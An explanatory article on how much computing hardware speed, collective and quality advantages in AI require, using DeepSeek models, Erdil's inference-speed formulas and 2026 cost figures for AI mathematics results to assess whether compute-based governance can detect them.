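# How much compute speed, collective and quality advantages in AI need, and whether governance can see it

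## What are speed, collective and quality advantages, and what is a compute footprint?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of ability at which an AI system greatly outperforms the best human minds across most kinds of intellectual work. Such a system would run on computer chips, which fill buildings, draw electricity and cost money, so governments have taken an interest in tracking advanced AI through its computing power, or "compute". Counting chips is easier than judging how clever a program is. How well this works depends on what makes the system superior. A program that thinks as people do but faster needs different hardware from a large workforce of identical programs, and a program that has better ideas may need no unusual hardware. A common claim in AI policy is that a large fleet of programs would be easy to notice, while a single very capable one might not be.

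### Three ways of surpassing people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these possibilities in chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). By "much" he meant several orders of magnitude. His example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

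A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Those systems include companies, universities and states. A thousand AI programs that together outperform one engineer would not qualify, because an ordinary engineering firm already does that. Bostrom's example of work that suits a collective is building a space shuttle, because different engineers can work on different components at the same time.

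Bostrom defined quality superintelligence as a system that thinks no more slowly than a person does and is "vastly qualitatively smarter". He doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce a work equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He also compared humans with elephants and whales, which probably have more raw computational power in their brains but lack complex language and engineering. He attributed much of the human advantage to the brain's architecture. If he was right, a very large gain in quality can come without any extra computation.

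An AI system can have a speed, collective or quality advantage without being superintelligent. It has a speed advantage if it does what a human mind can do, but much faster. It has a collective advantage if it outperforms people by running many cooperating copies at once. It has a quality advantage if it solves problems that people cannot solve in practice, without needing more speed or more copies.

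*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares speed, collective and quality advantages to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. It explains that a fast enough single mind should be able to do whatever a comparable collective can, but that adding minds is a poor substitute for speed. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A collective has to split the task and spend time communicating, and it cannot finish an indivisible piece of work faster than its members can. In the discussion under the guide, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Other readers answered that earlier scientists had already made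 the easy discoveries. A forum comment without its data is weak evidence, but either explanation is a reason not to infer a fleet's achievements from its size.

### Is quality just speed?

An old objection to the third category is that quality superintelligence is just a form of speed superintelligence. The argument is that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation by following the rules of a Turing machine, the idealised simple computer of computability theory, one step at a time. A human could therefore solve any problem a machine can, but far more slowly.

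Bostrom acknowledged the point in an endnote but kept the category for practical reasons. He argued that some problems have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that can be checked separately. They may also require concepts too deep for people to discover or use. He was fairly confident that a loosely organised collective could not solve all such problems, but less sure about a speed superintelligence, which he thought might solve some of them.

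The objection also assumes that the patient human already has the procedure. Someone with an arbitrarily fast computer still has to work out which program to run on it, and that is most of what intelligence is for. Improvements in speed and quality also have different effects. Doubling a system's speed halves the time every task takes, while a better method may make one hopeless task easy and not help with the next. The distinction is blurred, though, because a much faster search through possible designs can look from outside like better design sense. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) draws a related distinction between runaway growth in speed and runaway growth in intelligence.

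The practical version of the distinction is the one that matters for estimating hardware, because a slow route to an answer is no help if it takes a billion years. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes keeping AI systems safe by restricting resources such as memory, clock speed and electricity, but it concedes that an AI with such limits could think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

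### The hardware and its units

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer has to load before it can run the model. Developers create the weights by training, which means adjusting them using enormous amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average.

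Training compute and inference compute are both measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to create a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it afterwards. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, reaches roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the numerical precision common in AI work, so running at that speed for a day it would perform about 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

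Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the processing power of one H100. As a rough rule, it draws about 1 kW. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw 20 MW under this rule. The paper estimates more than 25 MW, based on 10.2 kW for each eight-chip machine and excluding networking, storage and cooling. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which lowers the power needed per H100-equivalent.

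A copy is one running stream of a model's work, such as one conversation or one agent working on one task. Copies can share chips, because a group of chips can hold a single set of weights and use it to process many copies in the same pass. The copies that share a pass form a batch. Batching is a large part of why serving millions of users is affordable.

A capability's compute footprint is the chips, power and running time it needs. Running time is included because forty chips do far more work in a year than in an hour, even though a photograph of them would look the same in both cases.

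### Adding up a footprint

One formula covers the running of a model:

**computing power needed (FLOP/s) = copies × tokens per second per copy × FLOP per token ÷ utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak computing power that does useful arithmetic. It is always below 100%, often far below, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. FLOP per token depends mainly on the size of the model, and is approximately two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight the token passes through.

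Suppose, using invented figures, that a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, so each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If a company runs 1,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens per second, they perform 1,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^16 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation, this requires 10^16 / 0.25 = 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s of installed capacity. That is 40 H100-equivalents, which draw about 40 kW.

A larger fleet raises the first factor in the formula, and a speed advantage raises the second. The effect of a quality advantage depends on its source. A bigger model raises FLOP per token. Longer thinking mainly raises the number of tokens per task, which the formula leaves out. Generating ten times as many tokens at the same speed occupies the same chips for ten times as long, and to finish in the original time, the copy would have to run ten times faster. A very long train of thought also raises FLOP per token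 somewhat, because the model has to relate each new token to the ones before it. Better training methods or better data may leave every factor unchanged.

Different mixtures of these advantages can require the same total compute. A hundred copies of a model at 500 tokens per second need as much arithmetic as a thousand at 50, so we can't tell from the total alone which advantage the owner has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as a choice between depth, where extra compute speeds up a sequence of steps, and breadth, where it adds parallel ones. Breadth can also substitute for quality. Sastry and colleagues point out that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by generating many candidate answers in parallel and choosing among them.

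The formula counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure processing power but not how much memory a chip has or how quickly it can communicate. This makes it least accurate for small numbers of copies. For a single copy in the example above, it gives 0.04 of an H100, but no such deployment exists, because all the weights have to sit in memory whether one copy uses them or a thousand do. Speed is also limited, because a model normally writes its tokens in order, each depending on the last, and for each pass the chips must fetch weights from memory and exchange partial results. Past some point, extra chips spend their time exchanging data. The formula is therefore a fair estimate for a large fleet but only a lower bound for a single copy.

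### Why compute attracts regulators

An AI system depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue for concentrating on compute because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

Compute is detectable in large amounts. A large AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips, consumes up to dozens of megawatts and occupies a building the size of several football fields, which requires permits. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and nobody else can use the same processing power while one customer is using it. Published algorithms are hard to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research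 team's talent.

The fourth property is that very few companies make the hardware. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips. It relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. These shares are several years old and can shift, but a supply chain with so few companies gives governments a few places to count chips before they are distributed.

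All four properties are strongest at industrial scale. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute in one project, but running one copy takes far less. Sastry and colleagues, who make the best-known case for governing AI through compute, say this makes it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running individual copies. Thieves could steal the weights, or a developer could publish them, and engineers can often compress a model to fit on more modest hardware. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that governments should regulate the development of powerful models as well as their use. They also recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls entirely, to protect privacy.

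### Seeing the chips and seeing their work

Debates about monitoring often treat detecting hardware and knowing what it is doing as the same problem. A satellite image may reveal a large data centre without showing what its hardware is used for. Sastry and colleagues note that finding an AI data centre is not enough to identify the models inside it. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and most of the centres that do AI work also do other work. Knowing who owns the hardware may not reveal who is using it, because cloud companies rent much of theirs to remote customers. To learn more, a regulator would need the operator to monitor its customers' work and report on it, which raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Arms control faces a similar difficulty with autonomous weapons, since a drone that picks its own targets can look and behave just like one flown by a human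 pilot.

An observer can know where AI hardware is without knowing what it runs, or the reverse. A company might tell a regulator exactly what it runs on a few dozen chips in an ordinary office building that no satellite would pick out. Or it might own one of the world's most conspicuous data centres, with every chip on a government register, and use a small part of it to run a model that nobody outside the company knows about. A fleet of copies that fills a whole data centre needs a building that is harder to hide, but an observer who sees only the building and its power lines cannot tell the fleet from a training run or a very popular chatbot.

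## How much hardware does one very capable copy need?

For a single copy, memory matters far more than arithmetic, because the hardware has to hold all of the model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, so this example uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is a reasonable choice because it is very large and fairly close to the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, a news report on the August 2026 version, gives it 53 points on a general index of ability, roughly 10 behind the best closed models.

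### The minimum for one copy

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights), of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it contains many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. The next token may need different experts, so all 1.6 trillion weights have to stay in memory even though only about 3% are used for each token.

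At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the model's 1.6 trillion weights take up 0.8 terabytes (TB). The actual size is larger, because DeepSeek stores only the expert weights at 4 bits and the rest at higher precision. Each copy also needs some memory for the text it has read and written so far.

AI servers usually hold eight chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so eight of them hold 0.64 TB, which is too little for one copy. The H200, a later version with the same arithmetic speed, has 141 GB, so one server holds about 1.1 TB, which is enough. That server counts as eight H100-equivalents. It draws about as much power as an electric shower, roughly 8 kW under the 1 kW rule, or 10 kW if it draws as much as the eight-chip H100 machine that Sastry and colleagues describe.

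One copy needs little arithmetic by comparison. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count towards it. V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and needs two operations for each, or about 10^11 FLOP per token, ignoring the extra work for long texts. Generating 60 tokens per second therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That speed is somewhat slower than the 78 tokens per second that the news report lists for DeepSeek's own service. One H100 can do 10^15 FLOP/s, so a single copy uses 0.6% of one chip's arithmetic capacity and less than 0.1% of the server's.

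The other seven chips are needed for their memory, but they also add computing power, so whoever can run one copy can usually run many. At 25% utilisation the server delivers 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, enough for about 340 copies at 60 tokens per second. Whether they all fit in memory depends on how much text each one has to keep in view, and DeepSeek has been quickly reducing the memory this takes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model, released in September, that keeps 890 bytes in chip memory for each token of context, so a copy with a million tokens in view needs about 0.9 GB. Eight ordinary H100s could hold that model's weights at 4 bits (about 0.37 TB) and have room left for nearly 300 such copies. This is an upper bound, since some weights need more than 4 bits and the software also needs space, but the order of magnitude should still be right.

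The minimum drops further for someone who will accept older hardware or a slow copy. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a single server with AMD chips from a generation released in 2021. The server handled 16 requests at once, even though the chips have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and the software has to unpack the weights as it runs. The server also has about 1.1 TB of ordinary memory, which could hold V4-Pro's 4-bit weights without using the AI chips. Each token would require reading about 25 GB of active weights, and memory of that type supplies at most about 375 GB per second. A copy running this way could produce at most about 15 tokens per second, and probably far fewer, but that may be fast enough for a question worth waiting a week for.

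### Paying for quality with size or with thinking

After training, an operator can get better answers by using a larger model or by letting the model think longer. A larger model uses more compute for every token, including the easy ones, while the operator can reserve longer thinking for the tasks that need it.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) divides extra thinking into sequential and parallel kinds. In sequential thinking, the model writes one long chain of reasoning and can correct its mistakes before answering. In parallel thinking, it makes many separate attempts, and the final answer is either the one a checker picks as best or the most common one. Tree search combines the two by extending several partial solutions and dropping the weak ones.

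Parallel sampling uses many copies of a model to attempt the same question. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A hundred copies would fit on the server described above, so this improvement takes no extra hardware. But it requires a reliable way to recognise the correct answer, such as a program that checks proofs. A majority vote would fail, because the correct answer would turn up only about twice in a hundred attempts. Attempts by the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller than this calculation gives.

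DeepSeek released V4-Pro alongside the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash and tested both at several thinking settings, so its results can be used to compare the effects of model size and more thinking. The models had room for about 8,000 tokens of text without thinking and 384,000 at the maximum setting.

| Test (score in %) | Flash, no thinking | Flash, maximum | Pro, no thinking | Pro, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
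| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 1.0 | 33.0 | 0.4 | 38.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer) | 49.1 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (recall of facts) | 23.1 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 57.9 |

In mathematics, thinking accounts for almost all of the score and model size for very little. But the small model at its maximum setting scores lower on factual recall than the large one does without thinking, presumably because reasoning can't recover a fact that the weights don't contain. The computer tasks fall in between. A small model with plenty of time is therefore a good substitute for a large one on problems that can be solved from first principles, but a poor one when the answer depends on a lot of factual knowledge.

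Longer thinking has diminishing returns. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to accept an effort setting from 1 to 100 by penalising long reasoning more heavily at low settings. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the gain was reached at a setting of 60 to 80, with less than half the maximum number of tokens. This fits the pattern that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out to explain, in which each doubling of compute raises accuracy by about the same number of points.

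DeepSeek also tried teams, in which a lead agent creates teammates and assigns them parts of the job. With eight hours to rebuild a program, teams succeeded in 30% of attempts and single agents in 20%. The teams could do more computing in that time, so the result is weak evidence on whether teams use compute more efficiently. It does suggest that a server's spare capacity could be used to run teammates.

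### Trading training for thinking

If thinking can replace size, it can also replace some of the compute that went into training. The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out what this might mean for policy. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. (Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb:

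**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

Under this rule, giving a model trained with 10^24 FLOP 10,000 times its usual inference is equivalent to raising its training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it performs about as well as a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. This is one reason experts dispute legal thresholds based on training compute. But Ord notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that extra inference helps most when the solver can check an answer objectively or when the task would take a person a long time.

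Ord argues that the number of copies a developer can run depends on how much inference each one needs. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which the developer can use to run the model once training ends. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run "millions" of copies. But if the model reaches human level only by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord adds that this is much the same as running all the copies at a hundredth of the speed. The first human-level systems might even cost more to run than people cost to employ, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they changed the economy.

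This argument applies much more to fleets than to a single copy. A hundredfold increase in compute per copy rules out a million copies for most owners, but one copy uses so little of its server's arithmetic capacity that a hundred parallel attempts still fit on the machine. Ord similarly argues that stolen weights are worth less to a thief who wants to run a large business on them, because most of the cost is in running the model. But a thief who wants only a few hard questions answered is better off than before, since more models can reach the required level with enough thinking.

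Developers can do much of the extra thinking during training, but the argument also assumes that it happens every time someone uses the model. Forethought's essay gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Its neural network could suggest a move immediately, but it played much better when a search procedure consulted the network thousands of times before each move. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself using this search, then trained it to predict the moves that the search had favoured. The new network was stronger without any search, and stronger still with it, so DeepMind repeated the process. Each round used the results of long searches to improve the network's weights, and the improved network took no more compute to run than the old one.

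If language models follow the same route, the shortage of copies that Ord describes would be temporary. A developer would run the long thinking once, and later copies would need little compute. Ord expects a mixture of both in practice.

### What hard results have cost

Several AI results from 2026 come with a price or a token count, which gives a rough idea of the compute they used. The conversions below assume that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same money would buy twice as many chip-hours, and at $4, half as many.

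The best-documented case is in theoretical physics, where *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations. A world expert could finish most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with internet access and the ability to run code, got 49 right for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. Each model had only one run, so a repeat might differ by a problem or two. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on some problems, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

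Astra also wrote less than any of the other models. It used 0.92 million output tokens for the whole set, about 18,000 per problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 23 million and solved 27 problems, though its run cost only $37.42 because its tokens are cheap. Astra's advantage must come from its weights, which may be more numerous or better trained, rather than from longer thinking.

These calculations do not show a quality advantage, because experts could do them unaided. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to new cases, and say that current agents are poor at choosing what to work on. Larger tasks cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of complete physics research projects, Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per run, and the most expensive 5% of runs cost over $90. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol took about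 as long and cost $5.33.

The cost of solving open problems is less certain, because companies tend to report their successes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. The software blogger Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried at that price without success. He also wrote that Anthropic had just spent $100,000 on tokens to find weaknesses in cryptography.

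OpenAI's next release, in October, was much larger. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model, which has no public price. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports an average of "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute per result, which it converts very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they evidently did not need a large team.

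Leech and colleagues count results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems that the model attempted. If the failed attempts used as much compute as the successful ones, each result took about eleven times as much compute as the successful attempt alone.

Work on the Navier–Stokes problem is at the expensive end. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and it had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at the same time reached a solution 88 hours after the first of them started, having written approximately 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the compute at millions of dollars.

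| Result | Cost | H100-hours at $2 | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physics calculation | $2.33 | 1.2 | 9 minutes |
| One physics research project | $26.91 | 13 | 1.7 hours |
| One of the ten open problems | $200 (or $2,000) | 100 (or 1,000) | 12 hours (or 5 days) |
| One October result | $100–1,000 | 50–500 | 6–60 hours |
| One October result, counting failures | $1,100–11,000 | 540–5,400 | 3–28 days |
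| Cryptographic weaknesses | $100,000 | 50,000 | 9 months |
| Navier–Stokes, if it cost $2 million | $2 million | 1 million | 14 years |

These figures probably overstate the hardware, because a token price also has to cover profit, idle chips and the cost of developing the model. As a rough check, Astra handled about 77,000 tokens per problem in the physics calculations, excluding text it had already processed and stored. If it had as many active weights as V4-Pro, that would take 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP, or 30 seconds on one H100 at 25% utilisation. The price implies 70 minutes, which is 140 times as long. Astra is probably larger than V4-Pro, and utilisation may be lower, so the true figure is likely to be between the two, but the size of the gap is still a good reason not to treat prices as measurements of compute.

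Either way, one server could produce most of these results, and perhaps a harder one. During the Navier–Stokes effort, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents worked for about 50 hours and settled the regularity problem for the Euler equations, a related question about fluids without viscosity. A hundred copies of a model the size of V4-Pro would fit on one H200 server. OpenAI's internal model may well be larger, in which case a few servers is a better guess.

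No comparable figure exists for the most famous result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used.

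*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. At 10 to 20 tokens per line, that is 170 to 340 million tokens. One copy writing 60 tokens per second would need one to two months to write it, even without making any mistakes. Unless ordinary software generated much of the code, either several copies worked in parallel or one copy ran very fast or for a long time. Each of these is possible with or without a large data centre.

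Ord predicted an initial period in which AI costs more than people. For physics calculations, that period is already over, if it ever happened, because $2.33 is far less than the cost of a day of an expert's time. The Navier–Stokes solution fits his prediction better. It took so much inference that OpenAI could not have afforded to attempt thousands of problems at that price. The October results followed a month later at a tiny fraction of the cost, although most of those problems were probably easier.

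### The same ability on smaller machines

The hardware needed for a fixed level of ability keeps shrinking. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimated that a single high-end gaming card could run open models about as good as the world's best models had been 6 to 12 months earlier. DeepSeek's releases show the trend has continued on servers. The preview of V4-Pro, from April 2026, scored 45 on the index mentioned at the start of this section. A version of V4-Flash from the end of July scored 52, with less than a fifth as many weights. At 4 bits each, V4-Flash's weights take up at least 140 GB, which is too much for a gaming card with 32 GB of memory but could fit on two or three H100s. V4-Pro needs a whole server of H200s.

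V4-Pro improved from 45 to 53 between April and August with no change in size or architecture, so better training raised its ability without increasing the hardware needed to hold it. But the average cost per task rose from 5 to 25 cents, partly because DeepSeek increased its prices, and the newer version may also generate more reasoning tokens per task.

The September model, V4.1-Flash, continues the pattern. According to DeepSeek, before the later stages of training it matches V4-Pro at the same stage in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the weights and a quarter of the active weights. These fractions slightly understate its size because they leave out a separate memory component with another 196 billion weights. After full training, V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computer tasks, compared with the 89.1% that DeepSeek lists for Anthropic's much more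 expensive Claude Opus 5.

A developer's own scores deserve some caution. DeepSeek reported 87.9% for V4-Pro on the same test, while two independent evaluators, using different software around the model, measured 78.7% and 54.7%. Small models also seem to catch up on routine work sooner than on the hardest problems. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires more expert scientific knowledge, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek acknowledges this gap. There was also a gap on the physics calculations, where V4.1-Flash solved 27 and Astra solved 49.

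## How much compute does faster thinking need?

One server can run hundreds of copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 60 tokens per second each. Buying a hundred servers would not make a single copy write 6,000 tokens per second. The model produces tokens one after another, so more hardware speeds up a copy only if the chips can split the work on each token, and splitting the work takes time.

### What limits the speed of one copy

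A language model usually has dozens of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. To write a token, the chips run the latest piece of text through every layer, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out how long the chips spend in each pass reading weights, doing arithmetic and, if the model is spread over several chips, exchanging partial results.

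When a single copy of a model runs on one chip, reading the weights from memory is by far the slowest part of generating a token. An H100 can read about 3.3 TB per second, so reading its full 80 GB of memory takes 24 milliseconds. A model that filled this memory could write at most 41 tokens per second, because the chip must read all the weights for each token. If the weights were 16-bit numbers, the model would have 40 billion of them, and the arithmetic for one token would take only 0.08 milliseconds, about 1/300 of the reading time.

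All the copies in a batch share one reading of the weights, so about 300 can run together before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Up to that point, adding a copy doesn't slow the other copies down, if we ignore the memory needed for each copy's text.

### Why adding chips eventually slows a model down

The obvious way to read the weights faster is to divide them among more chips, which all read at the same time. But the chips then have to combine their results. Erdil's simple formula adds the two effects together:

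**time per token = 2 × L × R × h × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B)**

The last part is the time it takes to read the weights, where W is their size in bytes, N is the number of chips and B is the number of bytes each chip can read per second. Doubling the number of chips halves this time.

The first part is the communication time. L is the number of layers, and R is the number of times per layer that the chips add up their partial results, which is four in a standard design. Erdil divides each table of weights along its rows and columns, so each sum involves only about √N chips. Those chips pass messages around a ring, once to add up the results and once to hand out the total, which takes 2 × (√N − 1) steps. Each step has a delay of h, about one microsecond. The formula leaves out arithmetic time because the chips can do the arithmetic while they read from memory, as long as the batch is not too large.

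Adding one more chip saves about W ÷ (N² × B) of reading time and adds about L × R × h ÷ √N of communication time. The saving shrinks much faster than the added delay as N grows, so at some point they are equal, and beyond it every extra chip makes the model slower. Setting them equal gives the best number of chips:

**N = (W ÷ (B × L × R × h))^(2/3)**

Erdil applies this to Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, on H100s. Both are old by now, but the example shows how the formula behaves. The model has 70 billion 16-bit weights, or 140 GB, which a single H100 would take 42 milliseconds to read if it could hold them. With 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, L × R × h is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is about 133, and 133^(2/3) is about 26. With 26 chips the model writes 234 tokens per second, and no other number of chips does better. The same formula gives these speeds for other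 numbers:

| H100s | Reading (ms) | Communication (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 19.6 | 51 |

A thousand chips connected in a ring are hardly faster than two. In practice, engineers would connect such a large group in a tree, so speed would decline less steeply, but the reading time is already so short at 100 chips that adding more could save little.

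Making a model larger to improve its quality also makes it slower, even on the number of chips that makes it fastest. Erdil finds that the minimum time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, at least for models that use all their weights for every token. A model four times as large would run at about half the speed.

Speculative decoding partly gets around the limit of one token per pass. A smaller, faster model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, and a correction step gives the text the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If each token has an 80% chance of being accepted, a five-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass. The real gain is lower because drafting also takes time. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding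 roughly doubles the speed of a 405-billion-parameter model at a similar cost per token.

### What top speed costs

According to the simple formula, top speed takes fairly little extra compute. Chips use the least time per token when they do arithmetic constantly. With the best number of chips and a full batch, they spend about a third of their time on reading and arithmetic and the rest waiting for each other, so each token takes about three times the minimum chip time.

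Erdil calls this result unrealistic, because the formula counts the delay of each message but assumes that chips can send any amount of data at once. The amount of data grows with the number of copies, so an operator who wants speed has to run fewer copies in each batch, and each read of the weights then serves fewer copies. Erdil's fuller model also includes fixed delays of about 4 microseconds to start each calculation and 7 to start each exchange. For Llama 3 70B, 320 of each would add about 3.5 milliseconds per token, compared with a total of 4.3 milliseconds in the simple version.

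The fuller model makes speed look much more expensive. For DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, it gives a top speed of 215 tokens per second, with 14 H100s running a single copy. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost $36. If 54 chips instead run 247 copies at 116 tokens per second each, a million tokens cost $1.10. Going from 116 to 215 tokens per second, slightly less than a doubling, therefore multiplies the cost per token by 33.

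Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's also slow down as the batch grows because the chips have to read more of the experts in each pass. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, chooses 8 of its 384 experts for each token. For one copy, the chips read only about 2% of the experts in each pass. If a hundred copies choose experts at random, the chips have to read about 88% of them.

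Faster generation also takes much more hardware on newer chips. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports that, in tests, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A tenfold gain in speed therefore took about 30 times as much hardware for the same total output.

Even so, one fast copy needs little hardware. Shan and colleagues also tested TileRT, software that serves one user per server and avoids most of the time that chips normally lose between calculations. On one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, it ran a 744-billion-parameter model at 340 to 494 tokens per second, depending on input length. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the server counts as about 20 and draws about 20 kW under the rule of 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

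Going much further on ordinary AI chips is hard. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, that model could generate over 3,000 tokens per second on the same server with 4-bit weights, but delays take up most of the time. Shan and colleagues note that each generation of chips reads two to three times as much data per second as the last, while the wait before data starts to arrive has not improved. Erdil's comparison of older chips fits this. Between Nvidia's V100 and H100, two generations apart, the top speed for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights rises only from 105 to 152 tokens per second, though the number of chips needed to reach it falls from 102 to 24.

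### The speeds on sale in 2026

AI companies now sell speed separately from ability. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) found in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that the fast version at first generated more than 100 tokens per second, against about 40 for the standard one, but had slowed to about 70 by May.

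By November the premium had fallen to about twice the standard price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, still at up to 2.5 times the speed, and describes the fast version as the same model in a different configuration. Anthropic also offers it for the stronger Fable 5.2, at $80. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises the same 2.5-fold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol and a guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second for business customers.

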